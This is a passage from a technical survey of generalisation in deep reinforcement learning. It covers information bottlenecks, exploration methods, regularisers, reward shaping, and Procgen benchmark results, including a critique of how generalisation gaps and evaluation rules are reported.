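where ρ(s) is how often the policy visits state s (discounted), A is the advantage and Z is a constant that should make the probabilities add up to 1. If p is held fixed, maximising the average of log π(a | s) under it gives back the ordinary policy gradient. Taken literally, the definition fails, because advantages can be negative and average zero over the policy's own actions, which makes Z zero. The constant cancels out of the gradient, though, so the step works as a motivation for the new loss if not as a proof.

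Putting a code z between state and action, as in the classifier, then gives

L_IB = E[ −A(s, a) × log q(a | z) + β × KL( p(z | s) ‖ q(z) ) ]

To train the encoder, the algorithm computes z from the state and a separately drawn random number, so that gradients can pass through z. The loss for the information bottleneck actor-critic (IBAC) also includes the critic's error and an entropy bonus, each with its own coefficient. The critic, too, takes z as input, and the entropy bonus applies to the decoder's action distribution, q(a | z).

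The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalises information in the code. If it is too high, the code drops details the agent needs, and at the extreme the decoder can't distinguish one picture from another. If it is close to zero, the network can pass all the information through. Among values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the best was 10⁻⁶ in one of the paper's two environments and 10⁻⁴ in the other, so a designer would probably have to tune it for each new game.

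The bottleneck adds noise because its code is random, so selective noise injection applies to it as well. The noise-free policy uses the most likely code for each state instead of sampling one. When λ is 1, the spread of the code no longer matters, and the method reduces to a penalty on the squared outputs of the bottleneck layer.

### Tests on Multiroom and CoinRun

Igl and colleagues started with an artificial classification task. Each example contained two patterns that revealed its class, but only one still did so in the test data. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, so their test errors showed which pattern they relied on. Most regularisers performed about equally well, but the bottleneck did better, both when there were few examples and when the misleading pattern was almost as general as the reliable one.

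The next experiments used Multiroom, a grid world in which the agent must pass through one, two or three rooms, opening the doors between them, to reach a green square. The agent sees the whole grid. Each episode has a new layout, so there is no separate test set. The agent rarely sees the same state twice, especially with several rooms, so it can learn only if what it picks up in one layout also works in others.

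Agents trained with both the bottleneck and selective noise injection solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. All the other fully trained agents solved less than 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. These figures are averages over 30 runs. Selective noise injection slightly lowered the success rate in single rooms, where some extra randomness in the agent's actions seems to have been useful, and raised it in larger layouts. Because training and test layouts come from the same unlimited supply, Multiroom measures how well the methods help an agent learn, not whether they reduce a generalisation gap.

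CoinRun can test generalisation to unseen levels because its agents train on a fixed set of levels. Igl and colleagues used the same 500 training levels, network and PPO settings as Cobbe and colleagues, but tested only on new levels of the highest difficulty, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables. Every agent in the main comparison had a weight penalty and data augmentation, and some also had dropout, batch normalisation or the information bottleneck.

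Adding batch normalisation gave the worst result of all, although the same combination had performed best for Cobbe and colleagues. Batch normalisation had helped on its own in that earlier study, so the problem seems to lie in the combination. Igl and colleagues suggest an odd interaction with the weight penalty. They also suspect that a noisy regulariser destabilises training, and that its benefit doesn't justify this when the other two regularisers already provide most of it. They did not try selective noise injection with batch normalisation, which would have tested the second explanation.

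Dropout also lowered the test score. Suspending its noise reduced the damage, but all versions of dropout ended at about the same level, well below agents without dropout. Only the bottleneck with selective noise injection clearly improved on the weight penalty and augmentation.

With the bottleneck, an equal mix worked better than λ = 1, so the noisy term helped, but with dropout, λ = 1 learned fastest. To find out why, Igl and colleagues measured how far the policy being updated had drifted from the one that acted, as a proxy for the variance of the importance weights. The drift in the noisy term was much larger for dropout than for the bottleneck, which fits their explanation of the harm.

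Igl and colleagues also compared agents trained without the weight penalty and augmentation. Those with the bottleneck still learned faster, but their test performance started to fall as training went on. They seem to learn general features early and then overfit, as other networks do, if nothing else restrains them. The bottleneck therefore supplements the standard regularisers but can't replace them. The CoinRun results come from only three runs per method and one set of training levels. They concern what Igl and colleagues call feature robustness, which means recognising what matters in unfamiliar pictures. The experiments did not cover hidden changes in how the environment behaves, such as a different level of friction.

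### Seeing more of the training levels

Selective noise injection makes an agent's behaviour less random, although random actions had helped CoinRun agents more than dropout, augmentation or a weight penalty. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most earlier work treated generalisation as a problem of learning better features and overlooked that agents collect their own data. An agent that explores widely may learn things that help it in new levels even if they were useless in its training levels.

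They tested this in a 5 × 5 grid, with an agent that uses Q-learning to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent has no neural network. It stores its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each square and action, so there are no features to improve. In training, the agent starts in one corner and walks along an edge to the goal in the next corner. At test time, the only change is that it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

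One version of the agent explored by taking a random action with a small probability. The other chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √( log t / N(s, a) )

where t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state and c sets the strength of the bonus. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus, so the agent works through the whole grid. Both versions quickly learned the best route in training. From the new corner, the first did badly on average and its results varied widely over 100 runs, while the second reliably found the best route. Jiang and colleagues had picked the exploration settings that gave each version its best test score, so poor tuning doesn't explain the difference.

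Counting visits is impractical when every picture is different. For larger games, they developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which trains several estimators on different samples of the agent's experience. Each predicts a range of possible returns for every action, in the form of N quantiles, and θ_j is the j-th of these. The method separates two kinds of uncertainty:

σ²_epistemic = average over j of [ variance of θ_j across estimators ]

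σ²_aleatoric = variance over j of [ average of θ_j across estimators ]

Suppose two estimators agree that an action is equally likely to return 0 or 10. The epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 25, so the uncertainty comes from chance and more data won't reduce it. If one estimator instead predicts exactly 2 and the other exactly 8, the epistemic part is 9 and the aleatoric part is 0, and trying the action would help resolve their disagreement. EDE directs the agent towards actions of the second kind. The distinction is particularly useful with many levels, because an agent that can't tell which level it is in faces uncertainty that exploration can't remove. In 2023, EDE was the first method based on value estimates to reach the best scores on both Procgen and Crafter, another benchmark with generated worlds.

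### Reachable and unreachable contexts

The small grid is an easy case for exploration because the test corner is reachable, meaning that the agent could have walked there during training. Memorising the best action for every square would be enough, so it is debatable whether success there counts as generalisation. In an unreachable context, the agent starts in a state that it could never have visited during training. In CoinRun, for example, the agent cannot move from a training level into a test level with a different layout. If exploration helps in unreachable contexts, it can only help indirectly.

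Weltevrede and colleagues tested both cases in their 2023 paper, in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. It trained from 40 starting states, which differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorways. A reachable test set changed only the agent's position and direction. An unreachable test set also moved the doorways to an arrangement that had not occurred in training. The researchers varied how long the agent kept taking random actions, from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000, and stored all its experience so that none from early exploration was discarded.

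Across 100 runs, longer exploration hardly changed the training score, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally and improved the results on both test sets. The researchers concluded from the network's internal features that exploration had mainly improved its representations. This complicates Jiang and colleagues' argument. Their table-based agent shows that exploration can help without changing features, but for unreachable contexts it may help by changing them.

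*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to show how exploration could help an agent generalise. The agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. On the best routes, each colour always goes with the same move, such as "down" or "left". An agent that sees only these routes can learn the colours and ignore its position, and it then fails when the background is new. If it also visits the other arms in each context, every colour occurs with every move and is no longer a useful cue. Exploration has the same effect here as recolouring the background, but it doesn't require anyone to know in advance that colour is the misleading cue.

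The method in that paper, also called Explore-Go, starts each training episode with pure exploration that ignores the reward, for a random number of steps between 0 and a maximum K. The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start of the episode and learns only from what follows. In the cross, standard PPO solved all the training contexts but did not reliably generalise to new background colours. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly but did much better on the new colours.

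In the Procgen experiments, the agents trained on 200 levels of each game, with five runs per method, and the researchers regarded all test levels as unreachable. Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. It may have helped in three and done slight harm in two. In the three games where it may have helped, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the character hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent wasn't good at finding new places in the other games. The exploration steps also counted towards the total, so the main agent had less data than standard PPO.

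### Exploring without spoiling the estimates

Exploration has a cost that resembles the harm done by dropout. A DQN learns each Q-value from the reward it receives plus its own estimate for the next state:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taken over the actions a′

An exploring agent often visits a state only once and may never try the action that its policy would choose there, so its estimate of that action's value is little better than a guess. The network then has to fit a wrong target based on this estimate, and it may do so by learning a new accidental pattern.

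*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a version of the four-room grid small enough to calculate every correct value. Agents trained on 200 contexts and were tested on 200 unreachable ones. Adding some random moves to a DQN's stored experience improved its test score slightly but made its value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go improved both. It avoids the loss of accuracy because the agent doesn't learn from the exploration itself. After exploring, the agent follows its own policy from the new starting point and learns how much reward that policy actually gets from there.

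They also compared Explore-Go with agents that never stopped exploring, an idea taken from EDE. Those agents tried a larger share of all possible moves, yet they generalised less well and had larger errors in their value estimates, so the amount of exploration was evidently not all that mattered. The comparison used only this component of EDE, with a simpler way of rewarding exploration, so it doesn't show which complete method is better. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of accurate value estimates from that of wider coverage.

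Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze, where the agent sees only what is in front of it, and in simulated control tasks. Most of these tasks require reaching a particular place or position, so it is natural to start from somewhere else. The approach may suit other kinds of game less well, as the Procgen results suggest.

Selective noise injection removes dropout noise from the agent's behaviour, while Explore-Go adds deliberate exploration, but both are designed to keep unreliable estimates out of the updates. The random actions that worked so well on CoinRun lacked this protection. Jiang and colleagues also present exploration as a complement to regularisation.

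### Penalties without noise

Weight penalties, layer normalisation and weight normalisation add no randomness, so they avoid the problems that Igl and colleagues identified. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread for a single input, so it doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. Weight normalisation learns the length and direction of each unit's weight vector separately.

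Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested all three with a DQN on two small tasks. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it has to cross a grid and loses 100 points if it falls off an edge. During training, but not in the test, the environment replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones.

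The researchers did not use the generalisation gap. They calculated how much value the agent lost with each action a, compared with the best action a° available at that moment:

loss = Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a)

Here Q* is the true optimal value, which can be worked out exactly in tasks this small. The rational value risk is the sum of the losses over an episode. The rational risk gap is the difference between this risk in the test and its average in training. Like the generalisation gap, it can be small for an agent that does equally badly in both.

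Their theory puts an upper limit on the gap. One part of the limit grows with the difference between the training and test environments, and another grows with the range of value functions that the network can represent. Regularisers should reduce the second part. Reducing the limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, however, so the experiments have to test whether regularisers reduce the gap itself. The table gives averages over five runs for different strengths of weight penalty, with standard deviations for the gap.

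| Weight penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | −16.16 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 |
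| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both tasks. But in Cliff Walking, the reward rose by more than 50 points at every strength, including the two at which the gap hardly changed. The penalty therefore improved the agents in a way the gap doesn't measure. In Taxi, the gap without a penalty varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to estimate precisely how much the penalty reduced it. Layer normalisation worked better in Taxi and weight normalisation in Cliff Walking, so neither is a safe general choice.

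Qian and colleagues take the results as full support for their theory, but their tests are narrower than the problem in CoinRun. Taxi has 500 states and Cliff Walking has 48, and the agent can visit every test state during training. Only the effects of its actions change, and they become more predictable. The study adds evidence that penalties without noise can help a DQN cope with such a change, but it provides little evidence about new levels or unfamiliar images.

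### Choosing the reward on validation environments

In supervised learning, researchers often use a validation set, separate from the training and test data, to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use validation environments to choose the reward itself. Their method is meant for cases where an outside party will report how well a policy scored but won't reveal what happened. A company might run a security agent on a copy of its network and return only a vulnerability score. Without records of the episodes, the developer can't calculate a policy gradient for those environments.

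Their method, called GERS, changes the reward in the training environment to

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) lists the numbers that describe the state and action, such as joint angles and motor forces, and ν gives each of them a positive or negative weight. The aim is to find the ν whose trained policy scores best on the validation environments under the original reward:

maximise J_val(π_ν) over ν, where π_ν is the policy that maximises the shaped reward in training

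The search runs for up to 100 rounds. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES generates 60 versions of ν, and PPO trains a policy with each for 81,920 steps. Each policy then plays four episodes in each of 25 validation environments. CMA-ES shifts its next versions towards those that scored well, and the best policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

The experiments used four simulated bodies, from a pole balanced on a cart to a four-legged "ant". In the validation and test environments, two physical properties, such as mass and friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The method and one baseline, standard PPO, trained only under normal physics. The other baseline, domain randomisation, also trained on the 25 validation environments. The table shows average returns in 100 unseen environments over five runs.

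| Task | Standard PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS had a higher average than standard PPO in all four tasks and was roughly level with domain randomisation, although GERS received far less information about the extra environments. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. The lowest p-value was 0.0079, the smallest the test can produce with five runs per method. No result could have passed, even if every GERS run had beaten every PPO run. The data are compatible with a large benefit but can't establish one by this standard.

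Outside the range used for validation, the policies still worked in most tasks when one of the two physical properties exceeded three times its normal value, but performance dropped sharply when both did.

It isn't clear that the shaped reward causes the improvement. A full search trains 6,000 short-run policies, using about 490 million steps against 30 million for standard PPO, and repeatedly keeps whichever does best on the validation environments. Picking the best of many slightly different policies could raise the test score even if ν had no effect. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same search with an unchanged reward, which would show how much of the gain comes from selection alone.

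## Procgen: sixteen games and a disputed measure

Much of the early work on regularisation used CoinRun or small grid worlds, and a method that works there may fail in other games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced a broader test called Procgen, which consists of CoinRun and fifteen other games, all with levels generated from a random seed. Researchers still use Procgen to compare methods, but they disagree about what its scores measure.

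### The protocol

The games have little in common apart from their format. In Heist, the agent searches a maze for keys to open coloured locks and reach a gem. In BigFish, it eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In Miner, it digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. In every game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel image and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which have no effect in some games. The seed determines a level's layout, background and objects.

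An agent trains on one game at a time, in one of two difficulty settings.

| Setting | Training levels | Training steps | GPU time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | about 3 hours |
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | about 24 hours |

The test is zero-shot and draws levels from the game's full distribution. That distribution includes the training levels, but it has so many possible seeds that the agent will almost never meet a training level during the test.

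Both training sets are deliberately too small for agents to generalise fully. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels, and the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers recommended 500 hard levels because generalisation begins to appear at around that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an effect.

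The researchers also trained an agent on a fixed sequence of levels instead of random ones. It always began with the same level and moved on to the next when it succeeded, much as in an ordinary Atari game. It became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order of levels at test time, they found it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

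Rewards differ between games, so a raw average over all sixteen would mean little. Procgen therefore rescales each game's average return R:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the return of a policy trained with its view of the game blanked out, which shows the return an agent can get without seeing the game. R_max is the highest possible return, or an estimate where that is hard to work out. For StarPilot and FruitBot, R_max is the return PPO achieved after eight billion steps.

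In the easy version of Maze, for example, a mouse earns 10 for finding a piece of cheese, and the constants are R_min = 5 and R_max = 10. An agent that finds the cheese in 55% of new mazes has an average return of 5.5, so its normalised score is (5.5 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 0.10. The score is low because the agent does hardly better than one that can't see. In Miner, where R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 13, an average return of 8.4 gives a score of 0.60. A method's overall score is the mean over all the games.

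### Secret games in the 2020 contest

A researcher who tries many settings on sixteen public games may end up with a method that suits only those games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference whose organisers guarded against this by keeping four new games secret. Teams submitted training code and could not include a trained agent. The organisers ran the code separately on each game, for 8 million steps and at most two hours on one GPU, and then tested the agents on 1,000 random levels.

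In the final round, the ten best teams competed on all twenty games in two tracks. Agents trained on 200 levels per game in the generalisation track and on unlimited levels in the other. They also trained on the secret games before being tested on them, so only the levels were new to the agents. The secret games therefore tested whether a training method worked on games unfamiliar to the team that designed it.

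The winning team scored 0.608 with 200 levels, against 0.200 for the organisers' PPO baseline. With unlimited levels, the same team scored 0.768 and the baseline 0.370. Each score was the best of three trials, which inflates all of them slightly. Fast learning did not guarantee good generalisation, since the team that came second with unlimited levels (0.734) came eighth with 200 levels (0.445).

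The second-placed team in the generalisation track scored 0.529 with ordinary PPO, a weight penalty and careful tuning. It found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout. The winners used augmentation and found that small random shifts of the image worked most consistently. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the winners started from a different algorithm and applied augmentation in a separate phase of training.

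### Augmentation without a distorted update

How an algorithm uses augmented pictures can matter as much as which ones it uses. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a fault in the simplest approach, which is to alter the stored pictures and run PPO on them as usual. The agent chose its action after seeing the original picture s, but the update calculates the action's new probability from the altered picture f(s). The importance weight becomes

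w = π(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the network gave "jump" a probability of 0.5 on the original picture and gives it 0.2 on a recoloured copy. The weight is then 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, before the policy has changed. Igl and colleagues had shown that dropout distorts PPO's updates in much the same way.

The remedy is to leave PPO's own update on the original pictures and add two penalties:

G_π = KL( π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s)) )

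G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )²

The first is large if the policy acts differently on the altered picture, and the second if the critic values it differently. The full objective, for a method called data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), is

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α × (G_π + G_V)

with α set to 0.1. Only the outputs for the altered picture move to reduce the penalties, so the original picture acts as the target. The method assumes that the alteration leaves the right action and the value unchanged. Mirroring a picture often breaks this assumption, because left and right change places.

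Someone still has to choose the alteration, and the best choice is hard to guess. Ninja and Jumper both involve jumping between platforms, but shifting the colours worked best in one and passing the picture through a random filter worked best in the other. A version called UCB-DrAC chooses the alteration during training. Before each update, it picks one of eight using the same kind of rule that Jiang and colleagues' grid agent used to choose its moves. The rule favours alterations that recently led to high returns and those that the method has seldom tried.

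The table gives average test scores over the sixteen games in easy mode, as percentages of PPO's score in each game.

| Method | Test score (% of PPO) |
|---|---|
| Simple augmentation, best alteration for each game | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 138.1 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 126.6 |
| DrAC, value penalty only | 115.4 |
| DrAC, random cropping in every game | 132.7 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen at random each time | 103.4 |
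| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 |

Both penalties contribute, but the choice of alteration matters more than either. DrAC's lead over simple augmentation is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 10 points. Its advantage is clearer with unsuitable alterations. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, greyscale images or random filters made simple augmentation far worse than plain PPO, while DrAC with the same alterations did about as well as PPO or better. Raileanu and colleagues picked the "best" alterations by their scores on test levels, which favours the methods that use them. UCB-DrAC's result is more impressive because it learns which alteration to use from returns during training.

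The same comparison included the information bottleneck with selective noise injection, the most successful method in Igl and colleagues' CoinRun experiments. Across the sixteen games, it averaged 102.9% of PPO's test score, with a median of 86.2%. It did well in maze-like games such as Heist. The comparison used the settings that had worked best on CoinRun, so tuning on Procgen might have improved the result. Without that tuning, the benefit seen on CoinRun did not carry over to the full set of games.

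### Why a critic encourages memorising

DrAC keeps the usual design in which the actor and the critic share most of a network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing causes overfitting, because estimating value accurately requires more information than choosing a good action.

Their example comes from Ninja, where the agent earns 10 at the end of the level. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, one against a black background and the other against a blue one. The right move is the same in both. But a trained agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with γ at 0.999 the opening positions have different values:

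V₁ = 10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76

V₂ = 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

The opening scene doesn't show how long the level will be. The critic can reduce its error only by recognising the level, for example by learning that black backgrounds mean higher values. If the actor uses the same internal features, its choices may also depend on the background.

To check whether this happens, Raileanu and Fergus plotted a PPO agent's value estimates over one Ninja level. After training on 200 levels, the estimates rose almost in a straight line towards the end of the level, as if the agent could predict how many steps remained. This pattern was absent after training on 10,000 levels. Across training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, agents with larger critic errors also scored better on new levels. This correlation does not show that one caused the other, since training on more levels would both make values harder to memorise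 and improve generalisation.

Giving the actor and the critic separate networks would seem to solve the problem, but earlier attempts had learned very badly. The policy gradient is a noisy signal, and an actor that learns from pictures relies on the critic's steadier signal to develop useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the actor another quantity to predict, the advantage, which depends less on how much of the level remains because it only compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. Their decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC) trains the policy network to maximise

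J_DAAC = J_π + α_s × S − α_a × L_A

where J_π is PPO's policy objective, S is the entropy bonus and L_A is the squared error of the predicted advantages. A separate critic supplies the advantage estimates, and its errors never alter the policy network.

A further version, IDAAC, adds a second network that takes the policy's features from two moments in an episode and predicts which came first. The policy network learns features that make this prediction impossible, so they should contain no information about how far through the level the agent is.

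The next table shows scores over ten runs in easy mode. The last column gives the result of applying Procgen's formula to the published averages for each game. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) extends PPO by partly separating the training of actor and critic, but it still feeds value information into the policy network.

| Method | Training levels (% of PPO) | New levels (% of PPO) | New levels (normalised score) |
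|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.31 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 0.39 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 0.45 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 0.48 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 0.50 |

PPG is best on the training levels and IDAAC on new ones, as the argument implies. In Climber, both average 10.2 on the training levels, but on new levels PPG averages 2.8 and IDAAC 8.3. PPG does better than IDAAC on new levels in some games, including StarPilot and Chaser. Nearly all of the improvement comes from DAAC, since the network that predicts the order adds only 1.4 points.

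Separate networks alone don't account for the result. In four games, two other agents did worse than DAAC. One had a separate critic, but its policy network predicted values instead of advantages. The other predicted advantages but shared its network with the critic. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages works better.

The two ways of averaging also give different impressions of IDAAC. Its 163.7% is so high partly because PPO scores very little in some games, such as BigFish, where IDAAC averages 18.5 and PPO 3.7. On Procgen's own scale, IDAAC is about halfway between an agent that can't see and a nearly perfect one.

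### Scores from 2026

Newer methods do not always score higher. In August 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues reported in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* an average score of 0.40 on new levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. They used the easy setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps, so their result can be roughly compared with the 0.50 that IDAAC reached in 2021. Their agent learns Q-values with several networks, and each network calculates its targets using the actions the others choose, which reduces overestimates. The gains were largest in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, while Heist, Maze and Chaser remained difficult.

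The contest winner scored higher still, at 0.608, after only 8 million training steps. But the contest included four extra games and counted the best of three trials, so the winning method might not beat IDAAC under the standard protocol.

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the scene. It reports a significant improvement on Procgen games with 200 training levels.

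### One agent, two policies

At test time, an agent can draw its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable action, which is called acting greedily. One contest team's greedy agent got stuck when a wrong move left the scene unchanged, because it then made the same move again. The team's sampling agent behaved too erratically and died early. As a compromise, the team raised each probability to a power above 1 and rescaled. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. This improved the team's scores in every game.

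In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested how much the choice matters. He trained 48 PPO agents, three for each combination of eight games and two network types. Each agent trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels of one game. It then played those levels and 100 new ones under both rules, with 384 episodes for each combination of level set and rule. A policy that chose uniformly at random among the 15 actions played the same sets of levels. The table shows average returns for five of the games.

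| Game | Random policy: new levels | Sampled: new levels | Sampled: gap | Greedy: new levels | Greedy: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 17.89 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 1.22 | 25.79 | 0.88 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.57 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

In Miner, agents that sample their actions score five times as much as the random policy on new levels, but the same agents score about half as much as the random policy when they act greedily. Acting greedily also cuts the gap between training and new levels from 1.55 to 0.61. The gap shrinks because the greedy agents also do badly on the training levels, where their average falls from 7.48 to 1.21, so the smaller gap does not mean they generalise better. No fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other,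 because in FruitBot the agents do better when they act greedily.

Keshari suspects that greedy agents get trapped in loops, as the contest team had observed, and that a random move would eventually free them. He also tested whether the cause was that several of the 15 actions have the same effect. An agent might split the probability of moving left among three equivalent actions, leaving a less favoured move as the single most probable action. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing produced no statistically significant improvement in any game, which makes this explanation less likely.

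Published studies often don't deliberately choose how agents select actions during testing. Keshari examined the code for twelve Procgen studies, including UCB-DrAC, DAAC and Igl and colleagues' method. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions from the policy for agents trained with policy gradients. In nine of them, the testing code did not explicitly set the rule for selecting actions. Six also reported a running average over recent episodes during training, so their scores combine several successive versions of the policy. Keshari found no study that treated training and test levels differently, and he doesn't claim that any published score is wrong.

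Not every current study samples actions during evaluation. The main Procgen curves in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, show greedy scores on the 200 training levels. These scores are a sensible way to track learning, but they can't be compared with sampled scores from other papers.

### What the remaining randomness means

The two rules give nearly the same results when one action has almost all the probability. A standard measure of how far a policy is from that point is its entropy:

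H = −Σ π(a | s) × ln π(a | s), summed over the actions

With 15 actions, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent is certain which action to take, to ln 15 (about 2.71), when it chooses uniformly at random. A researcher might take a high value as a sign that the agent has failed to learn. Keshari chose his own cut-offs for suspiciously high entropy, and six of the eight games had agents above them.

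Much of that randomness was harmless. An agent that always goes left but chooses equally among three "left" buttons has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, although its behaviour is predictable. In each game, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choices among actions that had the same effect in a given state. When Keshari combined these actions, Miner's average entropy fell from 2.08 to 0.72. In four of the six suspicious games, agents clearly beat the random policy on new levels. Heist's agents did not, and BossFight's results were too variable to tell.

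### The random policy as a reference point

On Heist, the sampled agents' score on new levels, 2.88, can't be distinguished from the random policy's 3.15. Their gap of 1.54 alone could wrongly suggest that what they learned carries over partly to new levels. Keshari trained additional Heist agents for 25 million steps. Their average score rose to 6.94 on the training levels but stayed at 3.00 on new ones. These runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so the rise can't be attributed to the extra steps alone.

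Procgen's normalisation doesn't reveal the problem if a paper reports only the gap. Both scores have the same R_min subtracted, and it cancels out:

(R_train − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) − (R_test − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) = (R_train − R_test) / (R_max − R_min)

The gap between two good scores can therefore be the same size as the gap between two useless ones. For judging scores on new levels alone, however, R_min is often a stricter baseline than the random policy. In CoinRun, R_min is 5, the average score of an agent that can't see, while Keshari's random policy averages 3.28. He acknowledges that several of his agents that beat the random policy have normalised scores near zero.

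The reference point also changes the meaning of some earlier results. In Heist, IDAAC averaged 3.5 on new levels, 40% more than PPO's 2.5. Both scores are close to what Keshari's random policy earned, and IDAAC's equals R_min. The studies used different test levels, so their scores can't be compared precisely, but the 40% figure clearly overstates what IDAAC had learned.

Keshari found a similar problem in his comparison of two types of network. After 25 million steps on Heist, one had a sampled gap of 4.47 and the other 3.41, a highly significant difference. Yet both scored near the random policy on new levels, so the smaller gap is poor evidence of better generalisation. Whether their scores on new levels differed significantly depended on which random selection of levels he used, with p-values from 0.028 to 0.27. He recommends that researchers test one fixed version of the policy, state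 how it chooses actions, fix the selection of levels and report the random policy's score on both sets of levels.

His agents were weak, with an average normalised score of 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps. The scores of better-trained agents may depend less on the rule for choosing actions. The extended runs covered only three games. In StarPilot and FruitBot, the agents scored far above the random policy under either rule, but in Heist the greedy agents still scored below it on new levels.

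### Changing one thing at a time

Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that separate training and test levels only by seed. A new seed changes the background, layout and enemies all at once, and the experimenter can't hold any of them constant. Researchers therefore can't tell what the agent failed to cope with, even if they measure the generalisation gap carefully. Kirk and colleagues favour environments that generate levels but also let the experimenter set particular features.

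Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, offer an answer for visual features. Their environment is a side-scrolling platform game in which the background, the character's appearance, the lighting and other visual settings can each change separately. In every comparison, one visual setting differs between training and test, while the obstacles, physics and rewards follow the same rules. A policy's behaviour in the underlying state s then depends on the visual settings ξ only through the picture o:

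π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s), summed over possible pictures o

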